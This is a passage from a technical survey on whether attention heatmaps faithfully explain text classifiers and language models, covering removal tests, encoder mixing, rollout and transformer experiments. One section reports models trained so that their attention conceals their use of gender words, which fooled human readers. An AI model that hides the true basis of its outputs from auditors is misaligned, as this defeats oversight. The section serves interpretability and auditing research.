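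Pruthi and colleagues set the manipulated BiLSTM's remaining attention on the pronouns to zero in the gender task. The model still classified over 99 percent of the biographies correctly, because the encoder had already copied information from the pronouns to the hidden states of neighbouring words.

A model without an encoder, which applies attention directly to the word vectors, can't move information between words. Its accuracy dropped to about 50 percent when the pronouns' attention was set to zero. The vectors for the pronouns had grown much longer during training, which compensated for their low weights. A weight of 0.01 on a vector a hundred times as long contributes as much as a weight of 1 on the original. A low weight therefore doesn't guarantee a small contribution, even when no information moves between words.

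Attention weights can also be manipulated in models for tasks where attention clearly helps. On the task of reversing a sequence of symbols, a model with uniform attention was 88.1 percent accurate. A model with ordinary attention was 100 percent accurate and put 94.1 percent of its attention weight on the correct input symbol. A manipulated model put 0.01 percent of its weight there and was still 99.8 percent accurate. A model can therefore have misleading weights even on a task that benefits from attention, which is another reason for caution about the failed adversaries on bAbI and SNLI.

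#### What readers concluded from the heatmaps

Three graduate students then looked at heatmaps from three BiLSTM models for the occupation task. They saw 50 examples from each model and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. After each set of 50, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured the factors behind the model's predictions.

| Model | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Trust rating |
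|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Manipulated to hide gender words | 0% | 2.67 |

All three models were about 96 percent accurate. The students didn't trust Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary because it usually put all its attention on a single uninformative word, a behaviour its training objective rewards. The model that hid the gender words still highlighted words such as "medicine", so its heatmaps looked reasonable, and the students trusted them almost as much as the ordinary ones.

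Three readers are very few, although they agreed almost perfectly. The study also doesn't establish how many of the 50 predictions gender influenced. Without gender words, accuracy falls by only about three points, so the model may have needed them for only a small minority of the biographies. The 66 percent therefore doesn't measure how well ordinary heatmaps reveal bias. The study does show that a model can use gender without making readers suspicious.

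These models needed special training, and the ordinary occupation model put half its attention on the gender words, so the experiments don't show that attention normally hides what a model uses. They matter most when whoever presents the heatmap has a reason to mislead, such as a company whose hiring software is under investigation. An auditor could remove the gender words from the biographies and see whether the predictions change, a test that doesn't depend on the attention weights.

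## How the encoder affects both tests

The models that Pruthi and colleagues trained could use the pronouns while paying them little attention, because the encoder copied information about them into the hidden states of neighbouring words. An encoder can also do this without special training, and this copying alone could make attention fail both of Jain and Wallace's tests.

Suppose a review says "the film was truly dull", and the hidden state at "film" also records that the film was dull. A high attention weight on "film" then passes the criticism to the classifier, but gradient importance and deletion attribute the prediction to "dull". The measures disagree, although the weight correctly marks a hidden state that mattered. If the encoder copies the criticism into all five hidden states, the classifier receives it whatever the weights are, so attention fails the counterfactual test too.

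### Words and hidden states

*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) compared attention weights with the importance of each word and, separately, of each hidden state. The table gives the mean Kendall's tau for the paper's BiLSTMs. The gradient measure is the length of the gradient vector, not gradient times input.

| Dataset | Gradients, words | Gradients, hidden states | Deletion, words | Deletion, hidden states |
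|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| SST | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

Attention weights agree closely with the gradients for hidden states largely because of how those gradients are calculated. If the attention weights are held fixed, the gradient of the raw output with respect to $h_t$ is $\hat\alpha_t\theta$. Its length is the attention weight times a constant, so the two rankings would be identical. The useful part of the comparison is how much the agreement drops when the gradients are taken for the words instead of the hidden states. Jain and Wallace found higher correlations with the average encoder, which suggests that the drop is much smaller when the encoder doesn't mix words.

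Meister and colleagues also estimated how many words influence one hidden state. They measured how strongly each word affects it, converted these strengths to shares of the total, and computed the shares' entropy as a fraction of its maximum. The result is 0 if one word determines the hidden state and 1 if all words count equally. It averaged 0.71 on IMDB and 0.93 on SST. For a text of average length, this is equivalent to influence split equally among about 40 of 179 words on IMDB and 15 of 19 on SST.

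Another of their experiments suggests that an encoder can rearrange information to suit the attention weights. Accuracy fell from 90 to 76 percent when they froze an IMDB model's parameters and shifted its attention weights to a JSD of 0.67 from the originals, but stayed at 90 percent when they trained a new model whose weights differed by the same amount. They attribute this to the new encoder redistributing information among the hidden states, which would also explain how Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries classified so well.

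### Removing hidden states

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran their test entirely at the attention layer to judge the weights separately from the encoder. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and recomputed the output from the unchanged hidden states. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred during the classifier's training.

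Removing a hidden state doesn't rerun the encoder. For a model with a single raw output, the removal therefore has the same effect, whatever the encoder, as deleting a word from a model with an average encoder. Serrano and Smith describe their test as a lower bar than Jain and Wallace's because the weights only have to rank the attention layer's own inputs correctly.

Serrano and Smith trained 24 models on four datasets. One dataset contains Yahoo Answers questions in ten topics, and the others contain IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews with five or ten possible ratings. Half the models follow the hierarchical design of Yang and colleagues, in which the final attention layer weights whole sentences. The other half have one attention layer over all the words. They trained each design with a recurrent encoder, with a convolutional encoder that mixes each word with only the two words on each side,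 and with no encoder.

#### One weight at a time

Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random item did. In most of the exceptions, the two items had almost equal weights. This is evidence for attention as an explanation, but the difference in effect was often close to zero even when the weights differed by 0.4.

In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, removing the most heavily weighted sentence changed the predicted class for only about 9 to 14 percent of texts. For 84 to 90 percent, neither removing that sentence nor removing a random one changed the class. These texts average between 4 and 16 sentences, so one sentence is a sizeable part of the input. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often carry the same signal. For example, a question about sport may make its topic clear several times.

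#### Removing items in order

To allow for such repetition, Serrano and Smith removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed. A ranking that needs fewer removals explains the decision more concisely. They compared four orders: by attention weight, at random, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and by that gradient times the weight.

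Removing items in order of attention weight worked better than removing them in random order, but often much worse than removing them in order of gradient. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals than attention order for over half the test inputs. In all 16, gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as attention order did. Ranking items by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight usually worked slightly better than ranking them by the gradient alone.

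Gradient order has an advantage over attention order in this test. With two classes, the raw output is $z = \sum_t \hat\alpha_t s_t$, so its derivative with respect to $\hat\alpha_t$ is $s_t$. Ranking by gradient therefore puts the strongest support for the predicted class first. Attention weights have no sign, so a heavily weighted item may be evidence against the prediction.

Suppose three sentences have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and contribute −1, 3 and 1, giving a positive raw output of 0.6. Attention order removes the first sentence, which raises the output to 2.2 and strengthens the positive prediction. Gradient order removes the second sentence, which lowers the output to −0.43, so the class changes after one removal. But the first sentence still had a large influence, consistent with its weight.

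Serrano and Smith acknowledge that importance could also mean influence towards any class. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that heavily weighted items are reasons *for* the predicted class than against the claim that attention measures influence.

In their appendix, however, removing only the top item by attention changed the decision more often than removing only the top item by gradient in 14 of the 24 models. Someone who looks only at the darkest item in a heatmap would therefore often be better off with attention. The advantage of gradients must then come mostly from texts where several items have to be removed before the decision changes.

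#### Less mixing, fewer removals

Many decisions stayed the same even after a large share of the hidden states was removed. This was most noticeable in models with a recurrent encoder and attention over all the words, where most of a long text often had to be removed before the decision changed. With the convolutional encoder, decisions changed after much less was removed.

Without an encoder, the models' decisions changed after even fewer words were removed, and ranking words by attention generally worked as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. The Amazon model with attention over words had an unusually large share of texts that needed many removals, but even there, at most 12.4 percent of texts needed more than half their words removed to change the decision under any of the four rankings.

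This pattern fits the idea that recurrent encoders spread the evidence over many hidden states. But random order also worked better without an encoder in most cases, so those models' decisions were probably easier to overturn in general. Attention's improvement relative to gradients is therefore better evidence for this idea than the drop in the number of removals.

Among the models with attention over words, those without an encoder were also 3.2 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than those with a recurrent encoder.

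### Spreading the hidden states apart

Some researchers have kept the encoder and tried to repair its effect on attention. Making the weights sparse, so that many are exactly zero, gives a shorter list of highlighted words but doesn't stop the encoder from mixing information between words. The model can still use "dull" when its weight is zero if the hidden state at "film" contains information about it. With sparse weights, Meister and colleagues' BiLSTMs had a correlation of about 0.98 between attention and the gradient importance of hidden states. The correlation with the gradient importance of the input words was only 0.31 on IMDB, 0.25 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.45 on SST.

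Mohankumar and colleagues instead change the hidden states. They measure how alike the states are by their conicity, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean $\bar h$ of them all:

$$\mathrm{conicity}(H) = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos(h_t,\bar h)$$

Conicity is 1 when all the hidden states point in the same direction. It was between 0.43 and 0.77 for ordinary LSTMs, while the range for vectors in random directions would be 0.02 to 0.30. The value for random directions falls as the text gets longer, because $T$ perpendicular vectors of equal magnitude have a conicity of $1/\sqrt T$, which is 0.27 for a 14-word premise and 0.07 for a 179-word review.

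They lower conicity in two ways. Orthogonalisation changes the encoder itself. After computing a new state $\tilde h_t$, the LSTM subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the sum $u_t$ of the earlier states:

$$h_t = \tilde h_t - \frac{\tilde h_t\cdot u_t}{u_t\cdot u_t}\,u_t$$

The other method, diversity training, does not change the LSTM's equations but adds conicity, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss. The next table compares an ordinary LSTM with one trained for diversity on the tasks with two input texts. The correlation is Pearson's r between attention weights and gradients.

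| Dataset | Conicity, ordinary | Conicity, diverse | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, diverse | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.56 | 0.12 | 78.2% | 77.0% | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Quora | 0.59 | 0.04 | 78.7% | 78.4% | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| bAbI 1 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 99.1% | 100% | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| bAbI 2 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 40.1% | 40.2% | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| bAbI 3 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 47.7% | 50.9% | 0.39 | 0.67 |
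| CNN | 0.45 | 0.06 | 63.1% | 58.2% | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The correlation rose on every question-answering task, and by a lot on bAbI, though accuracy on CNN fell by almost five points. On SNLI the correlation fell, including when Mohankumar and colleagues used Integrated Gradients (from 0.38 to 0.26). SNLI's conicity dropped to less than a quarter of its original value, so similar hidden states can't be the whole reason attention and gradients disagree on inference.

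For the permutation test, Mohankumar and colleagues plot the median change in output. They report that shuffling the attention weights significantly changed the predictions of the diverse and orthogonal models, though it had barely affected the ordinary LSTM on several datasets. These modified models were less necessary for question answering and inference, where shuffling had already cut the accuracy of Vashishth and colleagues' ordinary models by 41 points or more.

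Serrano and Smith's removal test gave similar results. The diverse and orthogonal models' decisions generally changed after fewer removals, but on question answering the ordinary LSTM's decisions also changed quickly. The LSTM tended to attend to the answer word in the story, and removing that word's hidden state removed the answer.

Low conicity doesn't guarantee that each hidden state represents its own word. For vectors of length one, conicity equals the length of their average. If ten of a sentence's 19 hidden states pointed one way and nine pointed the opposite way, conicity would be only 1/19, or about 0.05. Shuffling the weights could then change the output greatly, even though the sentence would have only two different hidden states. The diverse SNLI model's conicity of 0.12 is below the random level of 0.27, so some of its states must partly cancel out in this way.

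Mohankumar and colleagues therefore needed evidence about the words themselves. They trained a separate program to extract a short set of words from which the model could still classify the text, and measured how much attention those words received. On SST, the ordinary model gave 35 percent of its attention to extracts that made up 24 percent of the sentence. The diverse model gave 62 percent to extracts that made up 17.5 percent. This result supports the repair more strongly than the permutation test does, because the training penalty doesn't directly reward attention to the extracted words.

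On Yelp, the ordinary LSTM gave 28.6 percent of its attention to punctuation marks, which made up 11 percent of the text. With diversity training, the share fell to 3.1 percent. The hidden state at a full stop may summarise the sentence before it, so the ordinary weights could correctly show where the information was, even though a shaded full stop looks odd in a heatmap.

### Tying hidden states to their words

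Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, try to keep each hidden state close to its own word. A classifier is trained only to predict the right label, so nothing makes the encoder preserve the word at each position. Tutek's doctoral thesis, *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling* (2022), distinguishes two resulting problems. In lateral information leakage, context from neighbouring states overpowers the word's own information, and in vertical information blockage, the encoder erases that information.

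Their tying method penalises the squared distance between each hidden state and the word's embedding:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-e_t\rVert^2$$

The constant $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A second method, masked-word training, also trains the model to predict randomly hidden words, which encourages the encoder to keep information about individual words. The table shows F1, in percent, with the trained additive attention weights, and the points lost when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled those weights.

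| Dataset | Ordinary, F1 | Ordinary, loss | Tied, F1 | Tied, loss | Masked-word, F1 | Masked-word, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 | 82.8 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 | 95.2 | 6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 | 91.5 | 66.0 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 | 87.5 | 26.5 |
| Anaemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 | 89.7 | 37.7 |

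Both methods made the predictions more dependent on the weights, though they usually lowered F1 by about a point. Tutek and Šnajder explain why by passing each hidden state through the classifier on its own, as if it had all the attention. In the ordinary AG News model, a single hidden state gave the correct label an average probability of 0.89, so the classifier could get nearly the same answer from almost any position. Tying lowered this average to 0.62 on AG News, and from 0.71 to 0.59 on SST.

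However, keeping the word's information in the hidden state isn't enough. Tutek and Šnajder also tried attaching the word's embedding to its hidden state, which preserves the word completely. On SST, shuffling then lowered performance by 4.7 points, about the same as in the ordinary model. The classifier could still use the information that had leaked in from other words. Tying probably works because it also leaves less room for that information.

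A preliminary experiment by Tutek and Šnajder with deeper encoders supports the leakage explanation. With a one-layer ordinary LSTM, shuffling the attention weights lowered performance by 5.0 points on SST and 13.4 on IMDB. With three layers, the drops were 0.7 and 1.4 points. More layers give the encoder more opportunity to mix information between words, and the exact attention weights matter less.

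The size of the F1 losses can be misleading, because a small shift in a model's outputs can cause a large loss. With equal weights, the tied IMDB model's F1 fell to about 31 percent, although labelling every review positive would give about 67 percent. The model must have labelled most reviews negative. Neutral words in a tied model have hidden states near the decision boundary, so if most of these states fall slightly on the negative side, averaging them can make the model label a whole dataset negative.

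F1 also stays the same when predicted probabilities change but predicted labels don't. Tutek's thesis adds the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label, which reflects both large and small shifts in probability.

### Training for stability instead

Kitada and Iyatomi (2022), in *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, interpret the same test in the opposite way, treating sensitivity to changed attention as a weakness. During training, they find the small change to the attention scores that would affect the prediction most and teach the model to keep its prediction despite that change.

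Their best variant still increased the Pearson correlation between attention and gradients, from 0.638 to 0.773 on CNN, from 0.741 to 0.808 on SNLI and from 0.517 to 0.647 on MultiNLI. It was also trained on extra unlabelled texts that the ordinary model didn't have, so the stability training may not account for the whole increase. Even so, a model can do better on the correlation test while its training discourages the sensitivity that the permutation test measures.

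Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) make stability part of their definition of good attention in *SEAT*. Their replacement weights must give nearly the same prediction as the original weights, rank most of the same words highest, and keep the prediction nearly constant when the weights change slightly. They criticise Mohankumar and colleagues for ignoring robustness.

The two aims are compatible up to a point, because a model's prediction could stay the same under small changes to the attention weights and still change when the weights are completely shuffled. But Hu and colleagues describe the ideal as a prediction that stays the same under changes of any size. A model with identical hidden states would meet that ideal, and its heatmaps would explain nothing. Stability is useful when a slight disturbance would otherwise produce a different explanation, but at the extreme it is the failure that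 Jain and Wallace reported.

### A better explanation or a different model

Methods that retrain the encoder produce a new model with its own hidden states, weights and reasons for its predictions, so they don't make an existing model's heatmap more faithful. A hospital that wants to know why its current system flagged a patient can't find out by training a more transparent one. These methods can help a developer who hasn't yet chosen a model, provided attention in the new model is more faithful.

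Better test scores are weak evidence that training has made attention a better explanation when the training almost guarantees those scores. Pushing hidden states apart makes the output change more when the attention weights are shuffled. Tying each hidden state to its word makes the encoder more like the average encoder, where the attention weight is a factor in the gradient, so some agreement between attention and gradient importance is automatic. Jukić and colleagues found that both kinds of training also increase agreement among other attribution methods, which suggests that they make the model easier to explain by any method.

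For sentiment classification, the diverse LSTM may be little more than a complicated way of removing the encoder. Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a model that applies attention to words processed separately. It scored 80.1 percent on SST and 88.3 percent on IMDB, against 80.0 and 88.5 percent for the diverse LSTM, so a developer could use the simpler model with almost no loss in performance.

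The question-answering results are better evidence for the repair. The word-by-word model scored 42 percent on bAbI 1 and 37.4 percent on CNN, while the diverse LSTM scored 100 and 58.2 percent, so the diverse LSTM must use context. Its attention still agreed with gradients much better than the ordinary LSTM's did.

Attention heatmaps can leave out part of the reason for a model's answer. If a story puts Sandra in the garden and another person somewhere else, the model has to connect "garden" with Sandra to answer "Where is Sandra?", and the hidden state at "garden" may already contain that connection. A heatmap that highlights "garden" then shows where the classifier found the answer, but not that the model also relied on the word "Sandra".

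## Running the tests on transformers and large language models

Jain and Wallace's models compute one set of attention weights per text, followed only by a small classifier. A transformer computes many sets, because it is a stack of layers, and in each layer every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own attention weights over the tokens it can attend to. Each layer also has several heads, which compute separate sets in parallel using different parameters. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 2,880 sets of attention weights for a 20-token sentence. To run either test, a researcher must first decide which sets count as the explanation.

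### Which weights to test, and what to hold fixed

One token's attention weights usually matter most. BERT's classifier uses the vector of a special classification token placed before the text, so that token's weights are the obvious choice to test. In decoder-only language models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the last position, so the obvious choice is the last token's weights.

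That still leaves one set of weights per head. Some researchers average over all layers and heads, some use only the last layer, and some pick a single head. A poor result for one choice may not hold for the others.

The counterfactual test also needs a new definition. Jain and Wallace could replace the attention weights without changing any hidden states. In a transformer, an edit in layer 3 changes the hidden states that layer 4 receives, so layer 4 computes different attention weights. The experimenter can let these later weights change, which measures the total effect of the edit, or replace them with the weights from the original run.

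The original test kept fixed all the hidden states that attention averages. In a transformer, only an edit to the last layer does this. Even in that layer, shuffling attention weights can change the output only if the weights belong to the token that produces the prediction.

An unchanged prediction is also harder to interpret. Each layer adds its output to a token's existing vector (a residual connection). By the last layer, the final token's vector may already contain the answer. Editing that layer's attention weights would then change little, even if the model relied heavily on attention in earlier layers.

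### Attention rollout

By the last layer, the vector at "film" may hold more information about other words than about "film". This mixing let Pruthi and colleagues' BERT models use information from pronouns they barely attended to. Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced in 2020, is meant to correct for the mixing by tracing attention back through the layers to the input.

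Rollout first averages the heads in each layer $l$ into one table of weights $W_l$, with a row for each attending token. It then allows for the residual connection by assuming that half of each token's new vector comes from attention and half from its old vector. Finally it multiplies the tables together:

$$\tilde A_l = \tfrac12 W_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \tilde A_L \cdots \tilde A_2 \tilde A_1$$

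Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for each token keeping its own vector. The classification token's row of $R$ holds the scores.

Take a two-layer model and three tokens: the classification token, "truly" and "dull", in that order. Suppose the first layer has these average weights:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.2&0.2\\0.1&0.1&0.8\\0.2&0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.1&0.1\\0.05&0.55&0.4\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

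In the second layer, the classification token's weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after the adjustment. The score for "dull" adds up the routes by which it can reach the classification token:

$$0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.26$$

The same sum gives 0.235 for "truly" and 0.505 for the classification token. A heatmap of the last layer would emphasise "truly", which has three times the weight of "dull", but rollout ranks "dull" slightly higher because most of what "truly" took in during the first layer came from "dull".

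The scores depend heavily on the assumption that the residual connection contributes half. Without the residual connection, they would be 0.64 for "dull" and 0.14 for "truly". In a real transformer, its share varies between tokens and layers with the sizes of the two vectors being added.

According to Neely and colleagues, rollout assumes that token identities combine linearly, based only on attention weights. It therefore leaves out the content of the vectors that attention averages, the feed-forward network in each layer, the differences between heads, and the final classifier. Its scores are also the same whichever label is being explained. Neely and colleagues used these scores when they found weak correlations on DistilBERT, so their results don't rule out better agreement for some individual head.

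We can apply the correlation test to rollout scores, but not the counterfactual test. The network never uses these scores as weights in an average, so there is nowhere to substitute different values.

Decoder-only models create a further problem because the first token can attend only to itself. Any score that reaches it in the multiplication stays there. If every other token gives the first one 0.2 of its attention in each layer, the first token has about 92 percent of the score after 24 layers, whatever that token is.

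### Shuffling self-attention

Vashishth and colleagues extended their permutation test to BERT and to a translation transformer. They shuffled the attention weights in one layer, then in two, and so on. Performance fell substantially on every kind of task, including classification of single texts. In their recurrent models, shuffling had reduced performance much less on single texts than on pairs of texts. Translation performance fell most when shuffling nearly cut off information from the source sentence.

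They explain the difference by saying that self-attention isn't a gate, because it compares each token with all the others. A simpler explanation is that the shuffle damages the hidden states. In the recurrent models, the classifier still receives an average of intact hidden states. In BERT, a shuffled layer mixes the wrong tokens together, and every later layer receives vectors unlike those it was trained on.

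The drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful. Scrambling the feed-forward networks would presumably ruin accuracy too, but that wouldn't show that their parameters explain a prediction. The experiment shows that BERT needs working attention layers. To support a heatmap, an experiment would have to show that moving weight away from the highlighted words does more harm than moving the same amount away from other words.

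Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, repeat Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to editing attention weights that a model learned jointly with its other parameters. The objection is stronger for transformers than for the original test, because so much of a transformer's computation follows the edited weights.

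### Pushing attention towards function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) run a more controlled experiment, making a small, deliberate change and predicting its effect in advance. They start from the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation relay information from earlier text to later positions. If these tokens do so by receiving attention, giving them more of it should improve the model's predictions.

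They tested GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two Llama 3.2 models, with one and three billion parameters, on Wikipedia text of up to 512 tokens. In every layer and head, they added a constant $\delta$ to the attention score $s_j$ of each function token before the softmax:

$$\alpha'_j = \frac{\exp(s_j + \delta f_j)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k + \delta f_k)}$$

Here $f_j$ is 1 for function tokens and 0 for the rest, and $\delta$ ranged from 0.1 to 2. This is gentler than shuffling because, within one head, it preserves the relative weights among function tokens and among the other tokens, and changes only the balance between the two groups.

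The predicted improvement mostly did not occur. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model showed no significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. OPT improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got worse by 0.3 points at 40 to 90 tokens, so its net change was near zero. The larger Llama model got worse at every value of $\delta$, by as much as 5.03 points. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive", and that function words contribute through the content of their hidden states.

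These results are uncertain for several reasons. The effects are in percentage points of "degradation", which Dangal and Shakya define only for attention, as the fall in average weight with distance. It is unclear what a point means for predictions. The evidence of harm to the larger Llama model comes from two random seeds, and the harm was greatest at a $\delta$ of 0.1, which raises a function token's weight relative to other tokens by only about 11 percent. The harm therefore looks more like noise than an effect of redirected attention.

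Dangal and Shakya checked that attention had moved. With $\delta = 2$, the average weight on function tokens five positions back rose by 16 percent in OPT and 24 percent in the smaller Llama model. But adding 2 to a score can multiply a small weight by as much as 7.4. For the increase to be only 16 to 24 percent, function tokens would already have to receive roughly 80 percent of the attention. The starting value for OPT, 0.0113, also equals the average over all tokens at that distance, so the check may have included content words. They acknowledge that they didn't check longer distances, where the lack of improvement matters most.

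Even with a perfect measurement, a lack of improvement would be weak evidence about whether attention weights are faithful. Training has already adjusted the model to predict text well, so a small change in any direction should barely improve predictions on average, even if they depended entirely on attention. Jain and Wallace test whether individual predictions change at all, and these can get much better or much worse while the average improvement stays near zero.

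In a deletion experiment on the same models, replacing prepositions with line breaks lowered the probability of a later word more than replacing the same number of content words did, at 16 of 21 distances. OPT therefore seems to use prepositions, even though it gains nothing overall from attending to them more. Ranking words by the benefit of extra attention would miss them.

Dangal and Shakya also offer evidence from a retrieval task. Each prompt contains four facts about people with made-up names, and the model succeeds if it ranks the right name above the other three. With the relevant fact 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded 84 percent of the time and the smaller Llama model 58.5 percent. Average attention falls by 82 percent between 5 and 80 tokens in OPT and by 90 percent in the Llama model. The model whose attention falls less therefore also retrieves better, though Dangal and Shakya call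 the retrieval result the opposite of what attention would predict.

The change within each model gives their view more support. OPT's success rate rose from 36 to 84 percent as the fact moved from 10 to 80 tokens back, while its average attention fell. But moving the fact also changed the spacing between the facts, which could explain the rise.

### Attention against gradients in chat models

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* includes a test much like Serrano and Smith's, but on input words. The test removes words in ranked order, 5 percent at a time, and records how often the predicted label flips. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. This is roughly the average share of predictions that have flipped, and higher is better. Attention comes from the last layer, and value zeroing measures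 the effect of blanking out one token's representation at a time. In BoolQ, the model answers a yes-or-no question about a passage.

| Dataset | Model | Attention | Gradient times input | Value zeroing | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Llama | 0.257 | 0.193 | 0.262 | 0.177 |
| IMDB | Mistral | 0.272 | 0.195 | 0.242 | 0.189 |
| SST | Llama | 0.331 | 0.306 | 0.346 | 0.287 |
| SST | Mistral | 0.355 | 0.284 | 0.349 | 0.290 |
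| BoolQ | Llama | 0.239 | 0.296 | 0.249 | 0.229 |
| BoolQ | Mistral | 0.278 | 0.302 | 0.258 | 0.234 |

On film reviews, attention was clearly better than gradient times input, which was often little better than random. This fits Basu and Chakraborty's results on SST.

On BoolQ the order reversed, and Llama's attention was barely better than random. This does not fit well with the claim that attention is more trustworthy when there are two texts to compare. Earlier layers may have already matched the question to the passage, so that little of this matching happens in the last layer.

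The paper also measures how much of a prediction remains when the model keeps a random selection of words, with higher-scoring words more likely to stay. This kind of test is easy to get wrong because different methods can keep different numbers of words. Before the paper adjusted the scores to make these numbers equal, random scores beat every established method in the comparison, but they kept 80 words of an IMDB review on average, while attention kept 17.

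With the adjustment in place, the paper runs the test in two ways, which differ in whether attention is held fixed. In the first, the model computes new attention weights for the reduced text. In the second, it reuses the weights from the full text, so removing a word can matter only through the loss of the information that word would have contributed under those weights. The second version resembles Jain and Wallace's decision to hold attention fixed when computing gradients.

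| Average for the two models | Attention | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attention weights | 0.493 and 0.461 | 0.504 and 0.467 | 0.427 and 0.365 |
| Original attention weights | 0.569 and 0.542 | 0.582 and 0.551 | 0.482 and 0.476 |

The paper takes the results with the original weights as a sign that attention is lacking as an attribution method. But gradient times input leads attention by only about 0.01 in either version, while attention leads random scores by 0.07 to 0.10. If attention's main weakness were that it ignores rerouting, holding the attention weights fixed should favour it, but this made almost no difference to the comparison.

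### Questions with a known source

None of these removal tests establishes which words the model used. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) instead use questions that let them tell where the model's answer came from. For example, a model answers "Newport" from memory when asked where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. The researchers then add a passage that puts the club in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", it must have taken the answer from the passage. If they add a second passage that puts it in Calgary, the answer also shows which passage the model used.

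One study tested five models of up to seven billion parameters on four datasets. One attention method takes the most influential head in the last layer and displays its weights. Another, called MechLight, searches every layer for the head that most favours the model's answer over the competing one and displays its weights. The study compared these methods with Integrated Gradients and with ablation, which replaces one token at a time with padding and is close to leave-one-out importance.

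Each method's score is one divided by the rank it gives the answer word, so the top rank scores 1 and the tenth scores 0.1. With two conflicting passages, the average score was 0.53 for MechLight, 0.44 for Integrated Gradients and 0.16 for the last-layer head. MechLight and the last-layer method both display a single head's raw attention weights, but they use different heads. A bad result for last-layer attention is therefore weak evidence about attention elsewhere in the model.

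Integrated Gradients was good at finding the answer word but poor at indicating which passage the model had used. Sun and colleagues measured how much the five highest scores in each passage reduced uncertainty about which passage was used. MechLight reduced it by 25 percent, ablation by 18 percent, and the other two methods by less.

MechLight leads partly because it uses both candidate answers, which it requires but the other methods don't use and an ordinary user may not have. It also selects heads that push the model towards "Ankara", and a head that does so by copying the word will naturally attend to it. That may be what happened inside the model, but Sun and colleagues note that later layers can cancel a head's contribution.

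In long texts, every method was biased by position. The attention methods tended to favour the earlier passage, while ablation and Integrated Gradients tended to favour the later one. These biases persisted when Sun and colleagues swapped the passages. A heatmap can therefore highlight the right passage only because it came first.

Their results also conflict with an ordinary removal test, in which they masked each method's top words in short passages about capital cities and measured the effect on the answer. The last-layer head had the highest score of the four methods on Qwen2.5 7B, at 128, but the lowest on Pythia 6.9B, at 96, compared with 115 for Integrated Gradients. The pattern was the same on a dataset of much longer passages. So the same way of making an attention heatmap can be the best method on one model and the worst on another, and a good removal score doesn't guarantee that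 the heatmap marks the source of the answer.

Sun and colleagues also examined cases where the highlights missed an answer word that the model had copied from the passage. The highlights often fell instead on phrases in the question, such as "in what country". The model needed the question too, so these highlights may be incomplete rather than false.

### Multiplying attention by gradients

MechLight improves on raw attention by using information about the output to choose a head. Other methods keep all the heads and use gradients to decide how much each weight matters. Grad-SAM, which Eggen and colleagues build on, multiplies every attention weight by the gradient of the chosen label's raw output with respect to that weight, and averages over $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

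$$M = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{lh} \odot \max(0,\, G^{lh})$$

Here $A^{lh}$ is the table of attention weights for one head and $G^{lh}$ is the table of gradients. Setting negative gradients to zero keeps only the weights that support the label.

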